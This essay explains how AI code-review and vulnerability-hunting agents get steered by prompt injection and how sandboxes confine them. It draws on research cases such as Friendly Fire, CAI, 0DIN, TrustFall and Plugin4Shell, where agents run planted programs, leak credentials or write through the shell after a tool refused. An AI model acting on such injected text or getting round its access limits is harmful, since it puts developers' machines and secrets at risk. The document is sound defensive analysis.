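# Sandboxing AI Security Tools That Read Untrusted Code

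## What AI security tools read, run and can reach

AI security tools are language-model agents that review code, hunt for vulnerabilities, or sort the changes and bug reports that outsiders send to software projects. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner never intended. People have looked for these flaws by hand for decades, with help from scanners that match code against fixed patterns, and language models have made the search much easier. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities from its own scans of open-source software and knew of only 97 that had been patched. These figures come from its guide for security teams, *Using LLMs to secure source code*.

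Much of what AI security tools read was written by strangers, a few of them hostile. A person who opens a malicious source file in a text editor usually comes to no harm. An AI security tool that opens the same file passes its text to the model that picks the next command, and the tool may also hold passwords, run commands and connect to the internet. The possible damage therefore depends heavily on the tool's authority, meaning everything it can read, change, run or contact while it works. A sandbox is an environment that reduces this authority by limiting the tool's access to files, processes and the network. Software outside the model enforces these limits.

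### A model, a harness and a loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent, a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only turns text into more text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first puts together a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the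 whole thing back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which may take hundreds of calls.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram to be added to a project's README, the introductory file that most projects have. The model requests a command that prints the file, the harness runs it, and the README's contents join the prompt a few items after the user's message. Codex labels each item by its source, but the model still has to process them all to choose its next step. An attacker can therefore plant text that steers the model, which researchers call prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) calls the injection indirect when the text arrives in outside data and the user is not the attacker.

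Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core program that controls what every other program may touch. They tested general-purpose assistants and left out coding agents, but the useful part of the comparison also applies to coding agents, which use the same loop. A model can request anything, but the request has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness, and the machine and accounts it runs under, therefore determine what the tool can do.

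### One review, from request to report

Suppose a company wants to use an open-source library, a package of other people's code, that unpacks archive files. Most libraries are at worst buggy, but some are used in supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches victims through something they depend on, for example by adding malicious code to a library that thousands of companies install. The company cannot tell in advance whether this library is malicious, so a developer copies the library's repository (its files and their history) and asks an AI security tool to scan it.

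AI security tools differ in which code they may be used on. Anthropic's *Claude Security* plugin, which runs on the user's machine, works on any repository the user can copy, including code the user did not write. Anthropic's terms for the hosted version cover open-source projects only if they are already part of the customer's codebase.

The next steps vary by harness. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts. The network company ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview model over more than fifty of its own repositories and also scanned the open-source projects it depends on. In a harness that follows this pattern, an agent reads the library from the top down and writes an architecture document. The document covers the build commands, the entry points for outside data, and the trust boundaries, where data from people the company does not trust meets code that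 relies on it. The agent also writes a list of tasks. The harness then starts the hunters, around fifty at a time, each with one type of attack and a hint about where to look.

Suppose one hunter is assigned to look for memory errors in the code that reads archive headers. It finds a size field that the code seems never to check. It writes a small program and a malformed archive to trigger the bug, compiles the program in a scratch folder and runs it. If the library crashes as predicted, the hunter has proof of the bug. If not, it reads the error output, revises its guess and tries again.

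A separate agent, with a different prompt and no ability to file findings, rereads the code and tries to disprove the claim. The harness merges duplicate findings. Because this is a shared library, another agent for each program that uses it then checks whether outside data can reach the faulty line. Cloudflare rates this tracing stage as the most important. A last agent writes the report in a fixed format.

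The work is divided among agents because one agent cannot cover a large project. Cloudflare estimates that a single session on a hundred-thousand-line repository usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of it before the model runs out of room for text. But every hunter works from the architecture document, which is a model's summary of what the library's authors wrote, so a planted falsehood that got into that document would reach all of them.

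The developer finally receives a ranked list of findings. Anthropic's plugin gives each finding a severity, a confidence level, an exploit scenario and a recommendation, and its report includes a section on which areas the scan covered. Two scans of the same code can turn up different findings. If the list is empty, the company will probably take that as approval to install the library.

### Reading, building, proving

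A review needs more authority the more it does. Some tools only read code, others also build the project and run its tests, and some go further and try to trigger suspected bugs, as the hunter above did.

A tool that only reads code needs permission to open and search files, plus a connection to the model, which usually runs on the vendor's servers. This access is enough to find real flaws. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security, its hosted scanner, the product can report findings without compiling anything, and Anthropic reports that several teams, including its own, have done well from source code alone. But the model can only predict what might break. It cannot test whether an attacker could reach the faulty line or whether a defence elsewhere already blocks the attack, so it takes people longer to separate real findings from false ones.

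Building turns source code into a program that runs. To do this, the tool has to run commands, write files and, usually, download the other packages that the project needs, so it needs network access for at least part of the job. It also has to run the project's build scripts, which, like its tests, are programs that the project's author wrote. A tool that builds a hostile project therefore lets an attacker run code of their choosing on someone else's machine (remote code execution) without having to fool the model first. Anthropic advises keeping the network open only during setup, saving a snapshot of the finished environment, and then cutting every connection except the one to the model.

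Proving a bug requires still more access. The tool writes new code to make the target misbehave, starts the target, and may need to send it requests as an attacker would. A convincing test also needs the databases and other services that the target normally relies on. When the proof works, the target does something its developers did not plan for. For that reason, Anthropic wants the target and the proofs to run in a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, with its outgoing traffic tightly restricted. It considers a container, a lighter form of isolation that shares the host's kernel, good enough for an agent that only reads code.

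Teams accept all this because proofs save them a lot of work. Anthropic reports that adding an agent that tries to refute each finding roughly halved the share of findings that nobody could exploit, and that requiring the agent to build a working proof brought false positives close to zero. Anthropic sells the model and is summarizing the experience of unnamed teams without giving data, so the exact size of the effect is unknown, though the direction is believable. Cloudflare also found that findings with a proof attached took far less time to judge.

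As a result, commercial tools tend to acquire more authority. OpenAI's *Codex Security* reads code, runs tests, explores attack paths and tries to reproduce the vulnerabilities it suspects. It may switch from reading code to building it partway through a job if a build would help confirm a finding. The authority such a tool needs depends on the most it will do, and a product with automatic validation will run untrusted code.

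### Where the tool runs

How dangerous a scan is depends on the machine it runs on, mostly because of the credentials available there. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder is allowed access.

Developers' own computers tend to hold many credentials. Anthropic's plugin runs there, inside a session of its coding agent Claude Code, and Anthropic recommends a mode in which the scan's agents proceed without asking permission at each step. In normal operation, the plugin writes only its results folder into the project and uses the network only to look up the user's open pull requests (proposed changes to a project that await review). But an agent steered by the code it scans could try whatever the surrounding session permits. The companion guide to securing source code says teams should never leave cloud keys, login keys or files of secrets where the agent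 can reach them.

AI security tools also commonly run on build servers. In continuous integration, or CI, a server builds and tests every change as soon as a developer submits it. These servers often hold the credentials for publishing a release, which makes them valuable to an attacker. Anthropic offers an add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub that has Claude review every pull request. Anyone with an account can open a pull request on a public project, so a stranger can choose when the tool runs and what it reads.

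The third option is the vendor's cloud. Codex Security copies the customer's repository into a temporary container, which OpenAI says it destroys when the job ends. This protects the developer's laptop but moves the risk to the vendor, which also gets standing access to the customer's repositories. Anthropic similarly uses its own servers to run code written by its claude.ai chat assistant, and describes the goal there as protecting its infrastructure, and its customers from one another.

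Operators can be wrong about what the tool can reach, wherever it runs. Anthropic describes a team that told the model it had no network access, but the model found that it could fetch files from GitHub. Another team's agent replied to a GitHub issue during a scan. No attacker was involved in either case. Add-ons make the problem worse. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

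### What the tool reads

An AI code review tool reads much more than code, because a model finds better bugs when it is given information about how the system works and what has gone wrong before. Anthropic advises giving the model whatever a new security engineer would get on the first day.

| Material | Why the tool reads it | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | To find the flaws | The project's authors, contributors, and anyone whose code they copied |
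| Comments in the code | They explain what the code is for | The same people; the compiler skips comments, so any text will fit |
| Documentation | For the design, the trust boundaries and the security policy | The project's maintainers and contributors |
| Configuration files | For settings and the list of dependencies | The same |
| Build scripts | To learn how to compile and test the project, and then to run them | The same |
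| Binaries (compiled programs and other non-text files) | To see what the project ships or tests against | Often unclear, and hard for a human reviewer to check |
| Pull-request titles and descriptions | To understand a proposed change | On a public project, anyone with an account |
| Issue text | To triage bug reports | The same |
| Output of other programs | Test results, crash logs, reports from other scanners | Partly the author of the program under test |

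The last row is easy to overlook. When Codex Security tries to reproduce a bug, it records everything the program prints and attaches it as evidence, so the program's author can put any text they like into that evidence. Documentation can also mislead an agent. Anthropic suggests keeping a threat model, a file that sets out which flaws matter for a system and which do not, in the repository so that the bug-hunting agent can skip known non-issues. This is sensible for a company's own code, but in a stranger's library, the stranger would be telling the agent what to skip.

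### The antivirus precedent

Antivirus engines face a similar risk. They inspect files from unknown sources, and they run with very high privileges so that they can inspect everything. They also have to unpack compressed and disguised files, and the unpacking code is complicated and prone to bugs. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, built a file that took over a Windows computer when Kaspersky's antivirus scanned it (Ormandy, 2015). He later found equally serious flaws across the Symantec and Norton products, some of which unpacked files inside the Windows kernel (Ormandy, 2016). An attacker could exploit them by emailing a file, even if the victim did not open it. In May 2017, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its own engine that could let an attacker run code remotely as LocalSystem, an account with control of the whole machine, when the engine scanned a crafted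 file (Microsoft, 2017).

It is less clear how often criminals used such flaws. Ormandy cited strong evidence of a black market in antivirus exploits, including a leaked price list, but Microsoft had no reports of the 2017 flaw being used against customers when it published the fix.

Ormandy's 2015 post urged vendors to sandbox the code that opens untrusted files. In October 2018 Microsoft did this for Windows Defender Antivirus, which it described as the first complete antivirus product that could run in a sandbox. Its engineers moved the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted input and unpacking containers, into a process with few privileges, and kept the jobs that needed full access in a privileged process. Disinfection, which rewrites an infected file, stayed in the privileged process because a hijacked scanner could otherwise have tampered with the file. Microsoft's current documentation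 still describes the sandbox as a feature that administrators turn on.

AI security tools closely resemble antivirus engines but are harder to confine. An attacker needed a programming error to take over an antivirus engine, and the vendor could patch that error. An AI security tool can do what a planted comment suggests even without such an error, because it works by acting on what it reads. The sandboxed half of Defender only had to inspect files, while a tool that proves its findings has to run the code.

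## What it means to trust an input, and why trusting all of them fails

An AI security tool acts on what it reads, so its safety depends on whether anything checks the actions that the text leads it to take. If nothing does, the tool implicitly trusts the text.

### Implicit trust

A tool implicitly trusts an input when the input can change what the tool does and nothing checks who wrote it or whether its author is allowed to cause that change. Every input changes a review in some way, so the main question is whether the change is permitted. The operator wants a faulty function in a library to lead to a finding, but does not want the library's code to choose which programs start on the laptop or which servers the laptop contacts. Trust therefore always concerns a particular effect. For example, a README may be allowed to shape the tool's description of a project but not to choose a command.

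*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts a coding agent's inputs by origin. When a developer starts a session, the trusted inputs are the developer's request, the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the developer's private settings. Everything from the repository or a command's output is untrusted, including settings files inside the project, since any contributor can edit them. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), which studies attacks on code-completion assistants, puts the boundary at the moment outside material enters the context window, the text a model works from at one time.

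Knowing who wrote an input is not enough to decide what it should be allowed to do. A company can be certain that one of its interns wrote a file and still refuse to let the file restart a production server. An agent can also be wrong about the author. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who tells a coding agent to apply only the fixes that a project's maintainer suggests in a GitHub discussion. The agents generally refused commands from strangers, but a comment that misled them about its author succeeded against Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents read the author's name from the same stream of text as the comment, so the commenter could tamper with the evidence of who wrote it.

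Believing an input is also different from trusting it. Suppose a README states that users must run a setup script before the library will work. Even if that is true, the script may also copy the user's passwords. An agent that confirms the README is accurate still doesn't know whether it should let a stranger decide what runs on the computer.

Safe parsing does not help either. Parsing a file safely means reading it without a programming error that lets its contents take over the program reading it. The antivirus flaws that Ormandy found were errors of this kind. A README is plain text, which is about the easiest thing for a program to parse, but even if a harness loads one without error, the model can still request a command because of the README's contents.

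### Hard cases

Many legitimate READMEs tell contributors to run a test script before they submit a change. If a developer asks an agent to test a library, and the agent finds such a script and runs it, the developer approved only testing in general, and the README's author chose the program. Unless something checked whether that author may choose programs to run on this machine, the agent trusted the README implicitly. This is still true if the agent reads the script first, because it is then judging whether the script looks harmful, and a clever author can make a harmful script look harmless. The trust becomes explicit if the developer names the script, or sets a rule in advance that project scripts may run inside a disposable virtual machine. Explicit trust can still be a mistake, but the decision was made by someone with the right to make it.

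A project's settings file can start programs without involving the model. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes TrustFall, an attack that the security company Adversa AI reported in May 2026. When a user opens a project folder, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI each ask whether the user trusts it, and the default answer is yes. If the user accepts, the tool starts the helper programs listed in a project file, such as a database connector. These programs run with the developer's permissions, so a malicious one can read login keys and contact an attacker's server before the model has done any work.

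Anthropic declined the report. Under its threat model, a user who accepts the dialog has consented to everything the project ships, including the helpers. Adversa AI accepts that boundary but disputes whether the dialog tells users enough. An earlier version of Claude Code's dialog warned that the project could run code through its helpers and let users trust the folder with the helpers switched off. Since version 2.1, the dialog has asked whether the user created the project or trusts it, and it no longer offers to switch the helpers off.

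The trust prompt covers the whole folder, and its protection depends on what users think the question means. The question makes little sense for someone about to run a security review, because they are reviewing the project to find out whether to trust it. Refusing is rarely practical. Gal Weizman of Forever Security said in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that a tool is unusable in a project the user has not trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic and Microsoft had declined his company's reports, citing the same kind of prompt, although one click on a file in a malicious project could expose the rest of the disk.

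Claude Code's GitHub add-on runs without a terminal, so nobody sees the dialog on a build server. A stranger's pull request can therefore include a settings file that starts a program as soon as the pipeline runs on that request. This implicit trust is built into the harness, so a better model would make no difference.

A signed release from a compromised maintainer is harder to classify. A digital signature proves that the holder of a certain key approved exactly this file, so if an attacker has stolen the key, the signature still verifies. The trust is explicit if an operator decided that this maintainer's signed releases may run their installers. It is implicit if a tool takes the signature as a reason to follow whatever the release's documentation suggests, because nobody decided to allow that. Explicit trust can also lead to harm, so the definition of implicit trust does not cover every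 risk. When an attacker holds a legitimate key, the remaining protection is to have limited what its signatures permit.

Attackers did something close to this on 5 June 2026. According to the threat-analysis site Halting Problems, they used a compromised contributor account to push a malicious change to durabletask, a Microsoft Azure repository. The change made a program run when someone opened the repository's folder in VS Code, and it also targeted Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

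### How an attacker borrows the tool's authority

The case against trusting every input rests on four premises. One is that the tool must read text an attacker can write, which is unavoidable when it reviews strangers' code. An operator can reduce the exposure by stripping out comments and skipping documentation, but this makes the reviews worse. The tool would also still read function names, error messages and the program's output, which the project's author writes as well.

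Models do not reliably separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with the older problem of SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the field separately, so that the database cannot run the contents as a command. Language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and developers can only train or prompt it to treat some of that text as less authoritative.

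*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well this works inside models. Chat models receive text with labels that mark each part as, for example, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. The researchers put identical web text inside each label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activity. They then labelled a whole conversation as the user's words and ran the classifier on it. For passages that read like a model's reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed its label.

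This test ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and the researchers found a similar pattern in other models. The confusion also helped attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, 2% succeeded where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

The argument also depends on the tool having authority the attacker lacks. A stranger who writes a README cannot read the login keys on a reviewer's laptop or publish a release from a company's build server, but a tool running there often can. If the tool could do no more than the stranger, the stranger would gain nothing by steering it. David C endorses a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

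The last premise, which is easy to miss, is that the harness carries out the model's requests without checking where they came from. According to Bouras and colleagues, the harness has the user's privileges, while the model's output determines which files and commands those privileges act on. If all four premises hold, an attacker can use the tool's authority by writing something that the tool will read.

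Computer scientists call this the confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. In it, Hardy recalls a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable form) at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own system folder, so the operating system allowed it to write anywhere in that folder, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

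Nobody had broken in, and each part had followed its rules. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license for the folder, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Making the compiler refuse certain file names did not help, because the folder held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. He proposed a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have needed to give it a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

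In a code review, whoever wrote the README is like Hardy's user, and the developer's keys are like the billing file. The tool has the developer's authority and receives suggestions from whoever wrote the README. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks of letting agents write software, describes the result in the same way, as injected content causing an agent to take unauthorized actions with legitimate credentials.

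Hardy's compiler and a language model can't be fixed in the same way. The compiler always had a record of which file was for statistics and which was for debugging, so its programmers only had to let it pass that information to the operating system. A language model has no dependable record of which sentence led it to request a command. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary software outside the model to limit what a confused one can do.

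The argument shows that an attacker can use the tool's authority. How often this will happen depends on the model, the harness and the attacker's skill, and only experiments can measure the rate.

### Friendly Fire

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, tried the attack on the task that vendors advertise. In the Friendly Fire demonstration, which Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf published in July 2026, the victim only asks for a security test of a library.

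The researchers installed Claude Code and Codex on Linux with no add-ons or custom settings. In each, they turned on a mode in which a classifier approves the commands it considers safe and asks the user about the rest. Vendors offer these modes for long jobs, as a compromise between asking about every command and asking about none. The researchers then copied geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and planted a disguised program in the copy. Nothing in geopy's own code used the program. The documentation presented running it as a normal part of testing the project and contained no blunt order that a model might recognize as an attack.

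Both agents explored the library, found the reference to the program and examined the program. They concluded that it was harmless and ran it on the host machine without asking the user. An attacker would then have had code running on the developer's computer.

Milanov and Khlaaf designed the files to fool Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The same files worked unchanged on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, two newer Anthropic models, and on Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the planted files were not part of the original geopy. In others, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway, so they trusted the files, in the sense of letting them determine what ran, despite having reason to doubt them. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither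 found one.

Friendly Fire is good evidence that such an attack can work against a stock installation, but much weaker evidence about how often it would. The researchers repeated it "numerous times, with success" on these models but give no count of attempts or failures, so the success rate is unknown. They stopped as soon as their program ran, without trying to gain higher privileges, move to other machines or break out of a sandbox. They argue that an attacker could go on to escape a sandbox, citing two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox from earlier in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the command ran directly on the host, without a sandbox, that users have to opt in to both modes, and that there were no reports of criminals using the method. Neither company responded to ITPro's request for comment (*The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*).

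A tool that builds and tests a project will run the author's programs anyway, so fooling the model generally adds little if the operator expects this and has isolated the tool. The developer in Friendly Fire, however, had asked for a security test with a general-purpose agent on an ordinary machine, and was relying on the classifier to stop anything dangerous.

The AI Now Institute advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can execute code. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agreed about the weakness, but in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blamed the combination of untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in a single process with only a classifier as a guard. His reading fits the argument better because, without the sensitive environment, an attacker gains little authority even by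 completely fooling the model.

### Hostile servers and clean repositories

A year before Friendly Fire, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) described a similar attack on CAI, a framework whose agents probe computer systems for weaknesses. These agents read replies from the system under test, so a hostile server can write part of what they read. The researchers built 14 variants of an attack that hid instructions in those replies. All 14 succeeded against CAI as it was at the time, and the researchers reported that compromise took under 20 seconds from first contact. They intercepted the final command before it ran.

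CAI had already wrapped each server reply in a marker telling the model to treat the contents as data. According to the researchers, the marker backfired because the model treated it as a sign that the contents were trustworthy. Such labels can help, and David C cites Microsoft work in which marking off data made injection harder. But a label is only more text in the model's input, and the model may misinterpret it.

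The agent's job also helped the attacker. An agent looking for security holes expects to find suspicious material and investigate it. In one run, the agent mistook the attacker's disguised command for evidence of a vulnerability and decoded it to learn more. A text assistant given the same material would have had less reason to investigate it.

Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) showed that an attack can work even when the repository itself is clean. It published the demonstration on 25 June 2026, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*. A developer asks Claude Code to set up a project. The setup steps look normal, but one is designed to fail, and the suggested fix makes the computer fetch commands from a server the attacker controls and run them. The attacker ends up with a remote session that has the developer's own privileges, according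 to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*.

The repository contained no malicious code. The harmful code arrived only at run time, so no human reviewer, scanner or agent could have found it by reading the files. The harm came from letting the repository's files determine what the computer would fetch and run. The demonstration involved a setup task, not a security review, but a security tool that builds a project before testing it goes through the same steps.

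### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models resist injection better. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Friendly Fire did not include Opus 5. Someone could reasonably hope that the premise about instructions and data will stop being true in practice, even if it stays true in principle.

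Even with no successful attacks in 129 trials, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% with 95% confidence, if the scenarios were independent samples of the attacks a tool will meet. Real attackers also tailor their attacks to a particular target. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment in February 2026. Five months later, the Friendly Fire attack worked on a coding agent running the newer Opus 4.8.

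Even a low rate adds up over many jobs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack succeeds in 1% of the jobs in which a tool meets one. If *p* is the chance of success in one job and the jobs are independent, the chance that all of *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each job, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 jobs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. The chance passes 50% after 69 jobs. Cutting the rate to 0.1% still leaves a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 jobs. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote of its browser agents that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

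The formula is too pessimistic in practice because it assumes that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's measurements of how often a strong attack got through Anthropic's older Opus 4.5: 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. From the 4.7% figure, the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Repeated attempts on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, since a target that withstands ten attempts is probably a hard one. But the success rate within a hundred attempts is still more than thirteen times the single-attempt rate.

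The calculation also covers only jobs that contain an attack. A company that scans a few libraries a month may never see a thousand of them. A vendor that scans code for thousands of customers might, and so might a popular public project, where an attacker can keep opening pull requests with almost no effort. A better model makes each attack on these operators less likely to work, but they still have to plan for one succeeding.

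### Whether a filter can catch injections first

Another proposal is to scan the material for injections before the model reads it, which works against crude attacks. After their 14 successful attacks, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning added four layers of defence to CAI and reported that no attack got through, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. They were testing their own defence against their own attacks, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who has studied the filter and written injections to evade it.

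Filters do worse when the text contains nothing obviously wrong. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible stories. OpenAI also says that systems that classify inputs as malicious or normal usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, and compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. David C warns in particular against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

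Filtering is even harder in security work. Repositories contain attack samples for good reasons, especially when the project is a security tool, and a filter that removed them would hide part of what the reviewer needs to see. In the 0DIN case, a filter would have found only setup instructions like those in thousands of legitimate projects.

Filters can still help by making attackers work harder. David C points out that attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so an operator who logs failed tool calls may notice an attack before it succeeds. But a filter that misses some attacks only lowers *p*, and the operator's calculation is otherwise the same.

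### Whether reputable sources are safe

Operators could also restrict the tool to code from reputable sources. This would reduce the number of attacks on it, but it would also rule out much of its work, since a company scans an unfamiliar library because it has no reason yet to trust it. Even the most reputable projects also receive issue reports and pull requests from strangers.

People with good reputations sometimes act badly too. The maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, added a hidden instruction telling AI agents to delete code. The AI Now Institute notes that Claude Code detected and refused the instruction, but some other agents did not.

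The channels that deliver software can fail as well. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, potentially affecting up to 5,000 users. The same article describes a group that had compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and exploited the stolen credentials within hours.

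The reputation of the add-ons that agents use is often hard to establish. The security company Ox Security analysed more than 540,000 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the company found an owner for 93% of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, but for only 70% of the servers that supply agents with outside tools.

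Careful operators try to get around this by reviewing one version of a component and restricting the tool to that version. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that undermined this precaution in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it, so an attacker could substitute other code and have it run without the user clicking anything.

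## How a sandbox confines a tool that reads untrusted code

After a prompt injection succeeds, a sandbox is the operator's main protection. Software outside the model enforces the sandbox's limits, so they hold regardless of what the model has read or concluded. If a comment in the code leads the model to request a developer's login key, the harness may well start a command to read it, but the operating system will stop that command from opening the file.

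### Limits and judgments

Other defences depend on a person or a system judging correctly. The model weighs a prompt instruction, such as an order never to run a project's scripts, alongside the other text it reads. A detector estimates whether text or a command looks malicious. At an approval gate, a person or a classifier reviews a proposed action and may wrongly let it through. *Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies the controls that AI vendors offer, defines sandboxing as a mechanism that limits what an agent can do even when the policy layer has authorised the action.

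Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 phishing exercise in which a researcher on the company's internal attack team persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials folder out of reach.

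The limit also has to be enforced at a low enough level of the software. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that the agents' access checks are in individual tools. When the file-writing tool refused a write, the same write succeeded through the shell, the program that runs typed commands. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI tools that test systems by attacking them. Every tool it evaluated enforced its limits in the software that directs the agents, mostly by checking the arguments of tool calls.

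NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which its AI Red Team published in January 2026, explains that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see or control what other programs do once the command launches them. The operating system can, because every process has to go through it. An AI security tool that builds and tests a stranger's project depends heavily on the operating system's controls, since the command that runs a test suite looks the same whether the tests are harmless or not.

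### One confined review, step by step

Suppose the company from the earlier example wants its tool to build the archive library and prove any bugs it finds. The run below combines the hardened container configuration in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* with the open-source system in *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), which gives each agent job its own small virtual machine.

In the fetch stage, an ordinary script only downloads the library's files. It does not install the package or open the folder in an editor or an agent, because either can run the library author's code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. The networked setup stage installs any other packages the build needs, and it should hold nothing worth stealing.

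The harness creates a fresh environment from a known image and copies the code into it. Ghosh's system leaves out the project's version history and files that usually hold credentials. Leaving these out matters most when a company reviews its own code, because even read-only access to a source folder can expose keys that developers left there. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on server clusters, recommends a new sandbox for every session, because one that persists across users can carry contamination between sessions.

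**The tool starts with no secrets.** A new program normally inherits its parent's environment variables, which are named values where developers often keep access tokens. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* therefore begins with a wrapper that removes anything resembling a credential before the agent starts. If a job needs a key, such as one that pays for calls to the model, a program outside the sandbox can add it to the outgoing request.

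The sandbox gives the tool read-only access to the code, so a hostile build cannot rewrite the files under review, and a scratch directory that exists only in memory. Anthropic's example allows 100 MB for temporary files and 500 MB for the agent's home folder, and it stops programs from running directly out of either. This rule suits a tool that only reads code, but an operator has to relax it for a tool that compiles its own proofs, which needs a scratch directory where programs can run.

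A program makes a system call whenever it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file or start another process. Each call a program can make exposes kernel code that may contain a flaw, so the sandbox blocks calls the review doesn't need. Docker, a container program, blocks about 44 by default, and a custom profile can block more. Anthropic's example also runs everything as an ordinary user, removes the administrator powers that containers can hold, and prevents programs from gaining new ones.

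**The container has no network connection to other machines.** Programs inside it can still talk to one another, so a proof-of-concept exploit can attack a server running in the same sandbox. Traffic that must leave the sandbox goes through a proxy, a program on the host that forwards traffic only to listed destinations and can log all of it. Ghosh's virtual machines have no network card at all. In a recorded demonstration, the proxy refused a request to the address where cloud providers hand out credentials to their customers' machines. A request to an unlisted website waited for a person's approval and failed when nobody gave it.

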